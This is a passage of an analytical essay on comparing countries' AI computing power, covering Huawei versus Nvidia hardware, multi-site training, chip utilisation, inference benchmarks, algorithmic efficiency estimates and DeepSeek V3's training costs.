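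Huawei's CloudMatrix makes up for weak chips by using more of them. Its 384 Ascend 910Cs, at 0.77 H100e each, come to about 296 H100e, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips comes to 180. CloudMatrix is 1.6 times as fast on paper, with more than five times as many chips. Having so many chips joined by fast links also suits mixture-of-experts models. Forrester reports that software can spread the experts over 320 processors, one expert per processor, whereas SemiAnalysis's test on the Nvidia rack used at most 32 chips.

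Huawei's systems use more electricity for the same computing power. By Epoch's figures, Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or about 2,100 watts each, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. At those rates a 384-chip Huawei system would draw around 620 kilowatts and a Blackwell rack around 150, so Huawei uses four times the power to get 1.6 times the speed. Most of the difference probably comes from the chips, which Huawei has to make with older manufacturing methods, and only some from the optical links. Cottier and Bye point out that China has plenty of energy, so its companies can meet the extra demand more easily than most.

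Epoch's cost estimates are probably not separate evidence from the gap in power per H100e. Epoch estimates $79,000 per H100e in Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2, but both sites work out at about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that it calculated cost from power. According to a forum post on a Huawei paper, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, the system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy.

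Huawei plans much larger systems, Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips that reach 120 exaFLOP/s (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That is nearly 8,000 trillion operations a second per chip, about ten times the 910C's 16-bit rating, so the figure almost certainly refers to a later chip running at 4-bit precision. If so, one cluster would provide about 30,000 H100e.

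Better links don't add chips to the national total, and Huawei is short of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A system that uses five times as many chips also needs more fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028.

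The software that divides work among the chips is also a weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. There is some evidence that large Chinese clusters work anyway. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster had about 38,500 H100e of computing power, half as much as Horinger.

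### Training across distant sites

A national total would matter more for training if a laboratory could use chips in several places for one run. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. This delay rules out splitting each layer of a model between cities that far apart, since 120 exchanges per pass would add more than half a second. It is much easier for each site to keep a complete copy of the model and pool its adjustments with the other sites once per training step, because 5 milliseconds hardly matters if a step takes several seconds.

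The amount of data is the harder problem. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights, each step takes 10 seconds of calculation, and the adjustment to each weight takes two bytes. Each site then has to send the other 2 terabytes per step. That takes 160 seconds on a line of 100 gigabits a second, so the chips calculate only 6 percent of the time. A bundle of lines carrying 10 terabits a second would cut the transfer to 1.6 seconds and raise that share to 86 percent. Engineers can also pool adjustments less often. Pooling every 20 steps would raise the share on the slow line to 56 percent, but the two sites' copies of the model drift apart in between, which can make the finished model worse.

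The leading companies have mostly chosen the expensive option. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Microsoft said in 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometres apart, to run the same training jobs. Epoch's table lists about 740,000 H100e in Atlanta and 450,000 in Wisconsin by June 2026, slightly more in total than Colossus 2.

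According to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, China switched on a research network in December 2025 that joins 40 cities and reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model and how often the sites exchanged data. In the example above, the same two sites run at 6 or 86 percent efficiency depending only on the line between them. The 98 percent is plausible for a small model on fast lines, but it is almost no evidence of how efficiently a run would work if it filled several large sites.

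Whether chips can work as one machine will matter more as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 should have only 1.8 million in early 2027, and the Chinese government's total for the whole country in June 2026 was 2.2 million.

Training across sites weakens the case for looking only at the largest site but doesn't remove it, because the links between sites have to be built and the other country can link its sites too. If China linked Horinger with the sites in Ulanqab and Wuhu without losing any performance, it would have roughly 250,000 H100e in one run, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

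### Countries A and B by largest site

Suppose A's 200,000 chips are split evenly among ten sites, each equivalent to 15,400 H100e, with no fast lines connecting them. B has 60,000 of its 80,000 chips, equivalent to 150,000 H100e, at one site. B's largest training run can then use almost ten times as much computing power as A's, though the totals are still 154,000 H100e for A and 200,000 for B. If A laid enough fibre to link all ten sites at 86 percent efficiency, it could put about 132,000 H100e into one run, and B's largest run would have only about 1.1 times as much computing power as A's.

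## Measuring how much of the capacity is used

Two countries with the same total in H100-equivalents (H100e) can do very different amounts of AI work, because a chip adds its full rated speed to the total whether it is training a model, waiting for data or sitting in a warehouse. Delivered compute corrects for this by multiplying the total by occupancy (the share of time chips are working) and by fraction of peak (the share of their rated speed they reach while working).

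Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s, of which 700 are working at any moment, and those 700 reach 40 percent of their rated speed. The company gets as much arithmetic done as 280 H100s at full speed.

Published figures for "utilization" often don't make clear which fraction they measure. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays the share of time a chip was running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can show 100 percent. A cloud company may instead mean the share of its chips that customers have rented, including chips the customers leave idle.

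### Chips waiting for power

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar. He said Microsoft could get enough chips but not enough "warm shells", meaning buildings with power already connected.

Amazon seems to have had the same problem a year later. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes allegations that the company receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some sites are not ready and have no electricity. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, values the stockpile at $5 billion. If a Blackwell chip and its share of the rack cost about $50,000, that buys 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100e. This is three times Huawei's Horinger site, but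 under 2 percent of the 16 million H100e that American cloud companies held at the end of 2025. It may also be only a month or two of deliveries, which would mean the chips are delayed rather than permanently wasted.

Every fast-growing fleet includes chips waiting to be installed. If a country's stock grows by a factor G each year and installation takes a fraction L of a year, the share of its chips that are running is G to the power of −L. With a three-month delay, a country whose stock grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, would have 79 percent of its chips running, and one whose stock grew by only 30 percent would have 94 percent. Sales and customs figures therefore overstate running capacity most for the country that is buying fastest.

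### Data centres without customers

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese local governments and state-backed companies built many data centres, often in remote provinces with cheap land and electricity, expecting laboratories to rent them for training. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese outlets, that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was unused. Demand had moved from training towards answering users, which favours sites near large cities. In July, Reuters reported that data centres in China were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus.

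Occupancy this low would change China's total more than any choice of precision. The official figure for the end of 2025 is 1.6 million H100s, of which 400,000 would be in use at 25 percent occupancy and 1.2 million at 75 percent. But the 2025 reports were mainly about new, government-backed halls. Alibaba and ByteDance run their own data centres and had plenty of users, so applying 25 percent to the whole country would almost certainly give too low a total.

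Evidence from 2026 suggests a shortage of good chips. Shilov reported that Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers wanted more than it could supply. The official total nearly tripled in the year to June, and in December DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were handling a substantial part of its live traffic. This is good evidence that new chips get used, but much weaker evidence that the halls that were empty in 2025 filled up, because a hall of older, mixed chips far from any city could stay idle while Huawei sells everything it makes.

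### Failures in training runs

Occupancy also falls when hardware breaks. Training suffers most because the chips depend on one another, so one failure usually stops the whole job. Engineers then find the fault, replace the machine and reload the last saved copy of the model, and the cluster repeats the work it had done since that copy was saved.

Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 but remains one of the most detailed. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced roughly three-quarters of them to hardware. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. ByteDance reported 97 percent in 2025 for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, after building software that finds faults and restarts jobs automatically.

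Larger clusters fail more often. Meta's figures work out to one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, so a run on 100,000 equally reliable chips would stop about every 30 minutes. If each recovery takes 15 minutes, Meta's cluster loses about 8 percent of its time, while the larger one would lose about a third. Companies that run such clusters must recover much faster or keep the job going without the failed chips. A failed server matters less in inference because the other servers can keep answering users.

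### What a working chip loses

A chip in constant use still runs below its rated speed, most obviously when it has to wait for data from memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an essay by the venture-capital firm Wing, estimates that a chip generating text for a few users does one or two operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with the two or three hundred it was designed to do.

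Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. One round of answers takes about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user. It also takes 869 milliseconds to read the weights from memory once for each answer token, however many users share those reads, plus about half a millisecond per user to read the records of their conversations. The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the round takes.

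| Users served at once | Time needed for arithmetic | Time needed for memory | Fraction of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 16% |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 56% |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 100% |

No real system reaches the last row. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth. The 30 percent also reflects time chips spend exchanging data, which the calculation did not treat separately. At 30 percent of rated memory bandwidth, the fraction of peak for 400 users falls from 56 to 17 percent.

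Operators recover some of this unused capacity with speculative decoding. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a rack using this technique and serving as many users as it can handle produces 400,000 tokens a second, or 62 percent of the theoretical maximum of about 640,000. That is close to the best case, and a rack with few users will do far worse.

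Long prompts make the memory problem worse. According to Wing, a study of 4,265 coding sessions found that an agent typically reads 126,000 tokens and writes about 252 each time it calls the model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million for 128,000-token prompts. By this estimate, the longer prompts cut output to one-fortieth, though the number of chips and their H100e total stay the same.

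The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. Wing describes a test from late 2024 in which eight AMD MI300X chips served the largest Llama 3.1 model at about 1,970 tokens a second, while eight H100s reached 643. The H100s had too little memory left over to serve many users at once.

Chips also fall well short of their rated speed in training. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of it when training its largest Llama 3.1 model. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, claims more than 50 percent on chips of the H100 generation and says publicly reported results are typically 35 to 45 percent. Badly tuned jobs can run at only 10 to 20 percent.

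Multiplying these percentages by an H100e total can overstate delivered compute. Meta measured its fraction against the H100's 16-bit speed, whereas H100e uses the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. Meta's 43 percent is therefore about 21 percent of the 8-bit speed, and using 43 percent would double the estimate of the work its cluster did.

### How software changes an unchanged chip

Software controls how a chip overlaps its calculations with its memory reads, which intermediate results it keeps and how it groups users' requests, so new code alone can raise the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second per chip in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, nineteen times as fast, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program for running models.

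Other chips gained less. Nvidia's B200 became five times as fast in two months on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while the older H200, running Nvidia's own software, did not improve in four months. According to Wing, the H200's software had already reached the chip's limit. A new chip has more room to improve because engineers have had less time to work on its software.

Testers can track these gains because they keep dated results. According to *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis repeats its benchmark tests when the software, drivers or models change, keeps the earlier results and links each data point to a public log. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) used the benchmark to follow DeepSeek V4 from its release day and found a hundredfold improvement in 26 days.

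The hardware didn't change during the hundredfold gain, so the first result was at most 1 percent of what it could do. The gain mostly reflects how unready the software was on release day. Even so, it shows that a measured fraction of peak can quickly go out of date. An analyst who applied AMD's February speed to a country's MI355Xs in May would have been wrong by a factor of nineteen for that model.

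### Huawei's Ascend 950DT against Nvidia's B200

In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek's charts let readers compare one model on both. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* (roughly, "5.7 times apart in hardware, only 2.7 times when measured"), a contributor's article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, uses values read off those charts.

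Huawei's Ascend 950DT read prompts at 36.9 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200 on average, about twice what the chips' rated speeds would suggest for a task that is mostly arithmetic. Huawei rates the Ascend at 804 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is 17.9 percent of the 4,500 trillion Nvidia gives for the B200. At the smallest batch, the Ascend read 29,900 tokens a second and the B200 read 79,500, and the ratio hardly changed when the batch grew fourfold.

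The B200 reached about half as large a fraction of its peak as the Ascend did, and the Ascend stayed within its rating. The contributor's explanation is that DeepSeek spreads the model over as few chips as possible when reading prompts, which saves communication and keeps delays short but leaves some of the B200's arithmetic unused. DeepSeek's engineers may also have worked harder on the Ascend code, and the charts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

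The ratio varied much more when the chips were generating answers:

| Requests per chip | Ascend 950DT (tokens a second) | B200 (tokens a second) | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93.1% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 83.9% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 64.8% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 46.9% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38.4% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 35.9% |

With eight requests, neither chip has enough work to fill its arithmetic circuits, and good scheduling matters more than hardware. With 256 requests, the B200's larger resources start to matter. The Ascend has about half the B200's memory bandwidth, so a share of 36 percent suggests that bandwidth is no longer its only limit.

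The Ascend does between 36 and 93 percent of the B200's work in this table, so it matters which row is closest to real use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a two-hour snapshot of the live service in which each user received about 138 tokens a second. In the charts, the Ascend gives each user about 210 tokens a second with 32 requests and 130 with 64. The contributor infers that the live service runs near 64 requests per chip, where the Ascend does 47 percent of the B200's work. DeepSeek has not disclosed the number of requests per chip, but even at 32 the Ascend would do only 65 percent.

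凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026; roughly, "DeepSeek opens its Ascend inference code") reports that the live service processes 26,030 prompt tokens a second per chip at full load, which is 82 to 87 percent of the speeds in the charts. The 138 tokens a second in its headline is the speed of one user's answer, though the headline presents it as the output of a whole chip. With 64 requests, the chip produces about 8,400 tokens a second in total, so a reader who trusted the headline would underrate it about sixtyfold.

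### Estimating use from outside

Companies rarely publish either fraction, so outsiders look for indirect signs such as power draw. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts with every chip working and 25 with every chip idle, because fans, cooling and idle chips still use electricity. If it draws 60, about 47 percent of its chips are working, since (60 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.47. To make this estimate, an outsider would have to know both limits and the site's current power draw. Satellite images of cooling fans can show that a building is running, but not how hard. Power draw is also a poor guide to fraction of peak, because a chip waiting for memory still draws a lot of electricity.

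Rental prices can fall because chips are idle or because a faster chip has arrived, even when every older chip is in use. MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a Chinese server with eight H100s fell from a high of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan in early 2025, or from roughly $4.30 to $1.80 per chip per hour. That drop is consistent with its reports of empty data halls. But large customers sign private contracts for years ahead, so advertised prices may apply only to the remaining capacity.

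Caching distorts token volumes, though they look like a more direct measure. 卜, in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (roughly, "DeepSeek fully opens its inference framework"), reports that one DeepSeek cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second. By 凤凰网's figures, 97.2 percent of the prompt tokens on the Ascend service are repeats for which DeepSeek has stored records, so each chip appears to process 929,600 a second while computing only 26,030. If Ascends processed all the prompts, 155 trillion tokens a day would keep about 1,900 chips busy. An outsider who didn't know about the stored records would infer about 69,000.

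World totals are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If prompts average 8,000 tokens and answers 1,000, about 560 million of those are answer tokens. That is less than 3 percent of the 20 billion a second that Epoch AI thinks GB200s and GB300s could produce, which, taken at face value, would mean the chips are almost idle.

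The chips clearly aren't idle, since companies are rationing access. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, and The Next Web describes Microsoft having to divide capacity between its cloud customers and its own products. The 3 percent figure is low partly because many chips are training models or running experiments, and probably because people use larger models than Kimi K2.6 for much of their work. Token demand was also growing about tenfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the capacity to serve it grew 3.4-fold.

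However, rationing doesn't prove that occupancy is high all day. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interviewer notes that developers take usage limits as a sign of a shortage, and at busy hours they are probably right. But a company with enough chips for its busiest hour has spare chips at night, which is why Anthropic rewards customers for working off-peak. If night-time demand is half the peak and lasts twelve hours, average occupancy can't exceed 75 percent unless the company uses the spare chips for other work, such as training.

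Executives' comments about shortages are useful mainly when they go against the speaker's interests. Nadella's remark about chips he couldn't plug in was awkward for Microsoft, so it is more credible than a claim that demand exceeds supply, which helps justify the next round of spending.

### Countries A and B at work

Suppose A's occupancy is 0.4, because its ten sites have few customers, and B's is 0.7. While running, A's chips reach 0.3 of their rated speed and B's reach 0.4, because B has better software.

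| | H100e | Occupancy | Fraction of peak | Delivered compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 154,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | about 18,500 |
| Country B | 200,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 56,000 |

B has three times A's delivered compute, although A announced three times as many chips as B. This ratio is uncertain because all four fractions are estimates and their errors multiply. If each could be a quarter too high or too low, B's lead could be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.4 times.

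## Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency

Delivered compute measures how much arithmetic a country's chips do, but laboratories differ in how much arithmetic they need. Suppose two laboratories train models that do equally well on the same tests, and one spent 10²⁵ FLOP while the other spent 2 × 10²⁵. The first has twice the algorithmic efficiency of the second. Analysts adjust for this with one more multiplication:

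effective compute = delivered compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency has no natural unit, so an analyst assigns one country's methods a value of 1 and rates other countries' methods against them. Anything that reduces the computation needed for a given result counts towards efficiency, including the design of the model, the choice of training text and the rule for adjusting the weights.

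Software that keeps chips from waiting for data raises the fraction of peak performance they reach, which is already part of delivered compute, while a design that needs fewer multiplications raises algorithmic efficiency. Comparisons in chip-hours combine both gains, so putting them straight into the formula would count the first gain twice.

### How researchers measure the gains

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and working out how much computation the best training method of each year needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in an early study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and found that matching it in 2019 took one forty-fourth of the computation, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012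 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

Models soon outgrow any single test, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by merging 38 tests of 179 models into one scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

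capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much a model gains from more computation and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the members of each family with the same recipe at different sizes. The average was 0.168, so ten times the computation raises a score by about 0.39. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a laboratory would have needed exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much.

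The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. It becomes fourfold with one Llama family and twentyfold with another, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The figure is also a residual, so it includes the effects of anything the analyst failed to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to economists' estimates of productivity growth, which they infer from the output that extra inputs don't explain. If a developer trained its model on a stronger model's answers, the estimate would count the computation behind the stronger model as algorithmic efficiency, so Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way.

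Other researchers have estimated efficiency gains through experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, then extrapolated to larger ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They found that newer text cut the computation needed 12-fold and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years.

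| Estimate | Period | Level held fixed | Fall in computation needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Score on two sets of text | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Score on ten fairly easy tests | 1.9× |
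| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Score on 38 merged tests | 6× (1 to 50) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, also cites a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year. About threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for language models up to 2025. At that rate, a country using year-old methods has a third of the effective compute it would have with current ones. That threefold gap is as large as the one between A and B when they first announced their chips.

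### Gains that grow with scale

The formula treats efficiency as one number per country, but some methods save more computation in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of notable training runs in 2023 gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

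That change, together with a better rule for dividing additional computation between more weights and more text, accounts for 88 percent of the progress Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from small improvements that worked equally well at every size. At the smallest scales, all the gains since 2012 total less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for large scales. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7-fold, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

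A country with small training runs therefore gets less from the same published method than a country with large ones. The economics paper describes an extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. In that case, multiplying a country's compute by an efficiency factor would overstate the capability of a country that has too little compute to use the algorithm.

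How much this matters for two large countries is less clear. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows smoothly between those points, the method's efficiency multiplier is about 1.24 times as large for a laboratory with seven times the compute. A 7-to-1 lead in delivered compute would then become about 8.7 to 1 in effective compute, a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the yearly rates.

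Davidson also shows how a company's own estimate of its efficiency gain can depend on the scale at which it compares methods. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. Its engineers would report a gain of about 3.3 times. If they instead tested the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, they might find that the old methods needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times.

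### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Most of these estimates stop before 2026, and progress may have sped up since. The newest evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are on text it hasn't seen. Researchers also report loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

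In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers adopt it as a common yardstick. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 percent a year and then by 14 percent.

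A lower loss can come from better methods or from a larger training run, so the sevenfold acceleration is not a sevenfold rise in the rate of algorithmic progress. The acceleration may also be temporary. In the forum comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model from around March 2026. The timing fits this explanation, which would make the steep part of the curve a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison.

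Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage where developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and made the same point about reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. An analyst using loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI's methods had not improved over that period, even though its models improved enormously.

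These data cannot rank countries, because each company chooses its own test text and its own way of splitting it into tokens. But they suggest that a laboratory's efficiency can change sharply within a year, so a national estimate based on 2025 methods may already be badly out of date.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known case in which a method seems to make up for missing chips is V3, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the laboratory trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and took less than two months.

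Several choices reduced the computation V3 needed. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The engineers did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16, which is faster. They also compressed the model's stored records of earlier text, which mainly reduces the memory needed to run it.

| Stage of training | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
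|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's release price would cost about $70 million. DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. The Wire China reports that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the American export controls. If that cluster was busy 70 percent of the time for a year, it did about seven times as much computation as the final V3 run.

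DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and training text and predicts about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours. The paper concludes that V3 follows the known relationship between computation and model size.

V3 was nevertheless unusually efficient for a model whose developers published their methods. Meta's model card, or fact sheet, for the largest Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100-hours, about eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3 used. Llama 3.1 came out only five months earlier, and DeepSeek's tests placed V3 ahead of the other freely downloadable models. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year, five months of normal progress would explain a factor of about 1.6 to 2.1. Some of the remainder comes from faster 8-bit arithmetic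 and fewer idle chips, which belong under fraction of peak. V3 is harder to compare with the leading American models because their developers don't publish how much computing they used.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in long chains of reasoning. Observers called it a "Sputnik moment", and many people took DeepSeek's results as proof that chip counts no longer mattered. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says R1 called into question the assumption that large computing budgets gave America a decisive advantage.

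### Whether efficiency replaces chips

In a guest post for ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang called it premature to say that export controls had failed, because the real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. A more general reply is that efficiency multiplies what compute can do. An article in Just Security explains that a better method lets a developer recreate an existing model with less compute or build a stronger one with the same compute.

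Suppose country X has 700 units of delivered compute, country Y has 100, and both adopt a new method that doubles efficiency. X then has 1,400 units of effective compute and Y has 200. X is still ahead by 7 to 1, and the gap has doubled from 600 units to 1,200, even though Y can now build models that used to take 200 units, which looks like a breakthrough. RAND likewise counts the ability to reinvest efficiency gains across a whole AI economy among America's advantages.

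The reply holds only if both countries get the method. If Y kept it secret, Y would have 200 units against X's 700, and the ratio would fall to 3.5 to 1. To cancel a 7-to-1 lead, Y's methods would have to be seven times as efficient as X's. That would take a head start of about 21 months if efficiency grows threefold a year, or about 13 months if it grows sixfold.

DeepSeek gave up any head start in efficiency by publishing V3's design and weights, so American companies could apply the same techniques on far larger clusters. Just Security points out that some Chinese companies share their advances openly while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Secrecy therefore probably widens America's lead now, though outsiders can't measure by how much. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, the argument that America gains more than China from every Chinese advance would be much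 weaker.

The strength of the reply also depends on the goal. If a government wants a model good enough to translate court documents, a method that halves the computation needed replaces half the chips, and X's extra compute is of little use for that job. The reply is strongest in competitions where more compute is always better, such as having the leading model or serving the most users.

The evidence since then is mixed on Heim and Huang's point about timing. According to the research cited by DoNews, after three years of controls the compute gap is large, but the gap in models is only about eight months. The controls clearly didn't stop Chinese laboratories from building strong models, but those laboratories also had smuggled chips, rented chips and more than a million H20s, so we can't tell how they would have done on methods alone.

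### Finding better methods takes chips

Researchers find most algorithmic improvements by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, and each trial uses chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle. It argues that more chips allow both more experiments and wider use of the finished models. How efficient a country's algorithms become therefore depends partly on how much compute it has now.

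Gundlach and colleagues add that methods which help most in large training runs can look unimpressive in small ones, and some might make a small model worse. A laboratory without spare chips for large tests could therefore discard a method as important as the Transformer without realizing it.

Scarcity gives engineers a reason to economise on compute, as when DeepSeek worked around the H800's slower links. The Wire China accepts that scarcity may spur efficiency but argues that if it were the main cause, start-ups with little compute would lead in AI, when the actual leaders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. This is a good argument against the idea that having almost no chips is an advantage, but a laboratory with a few thousand chips might still search harder for ways to save compute than one with a few hundred thousand.

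### How methods cross borders

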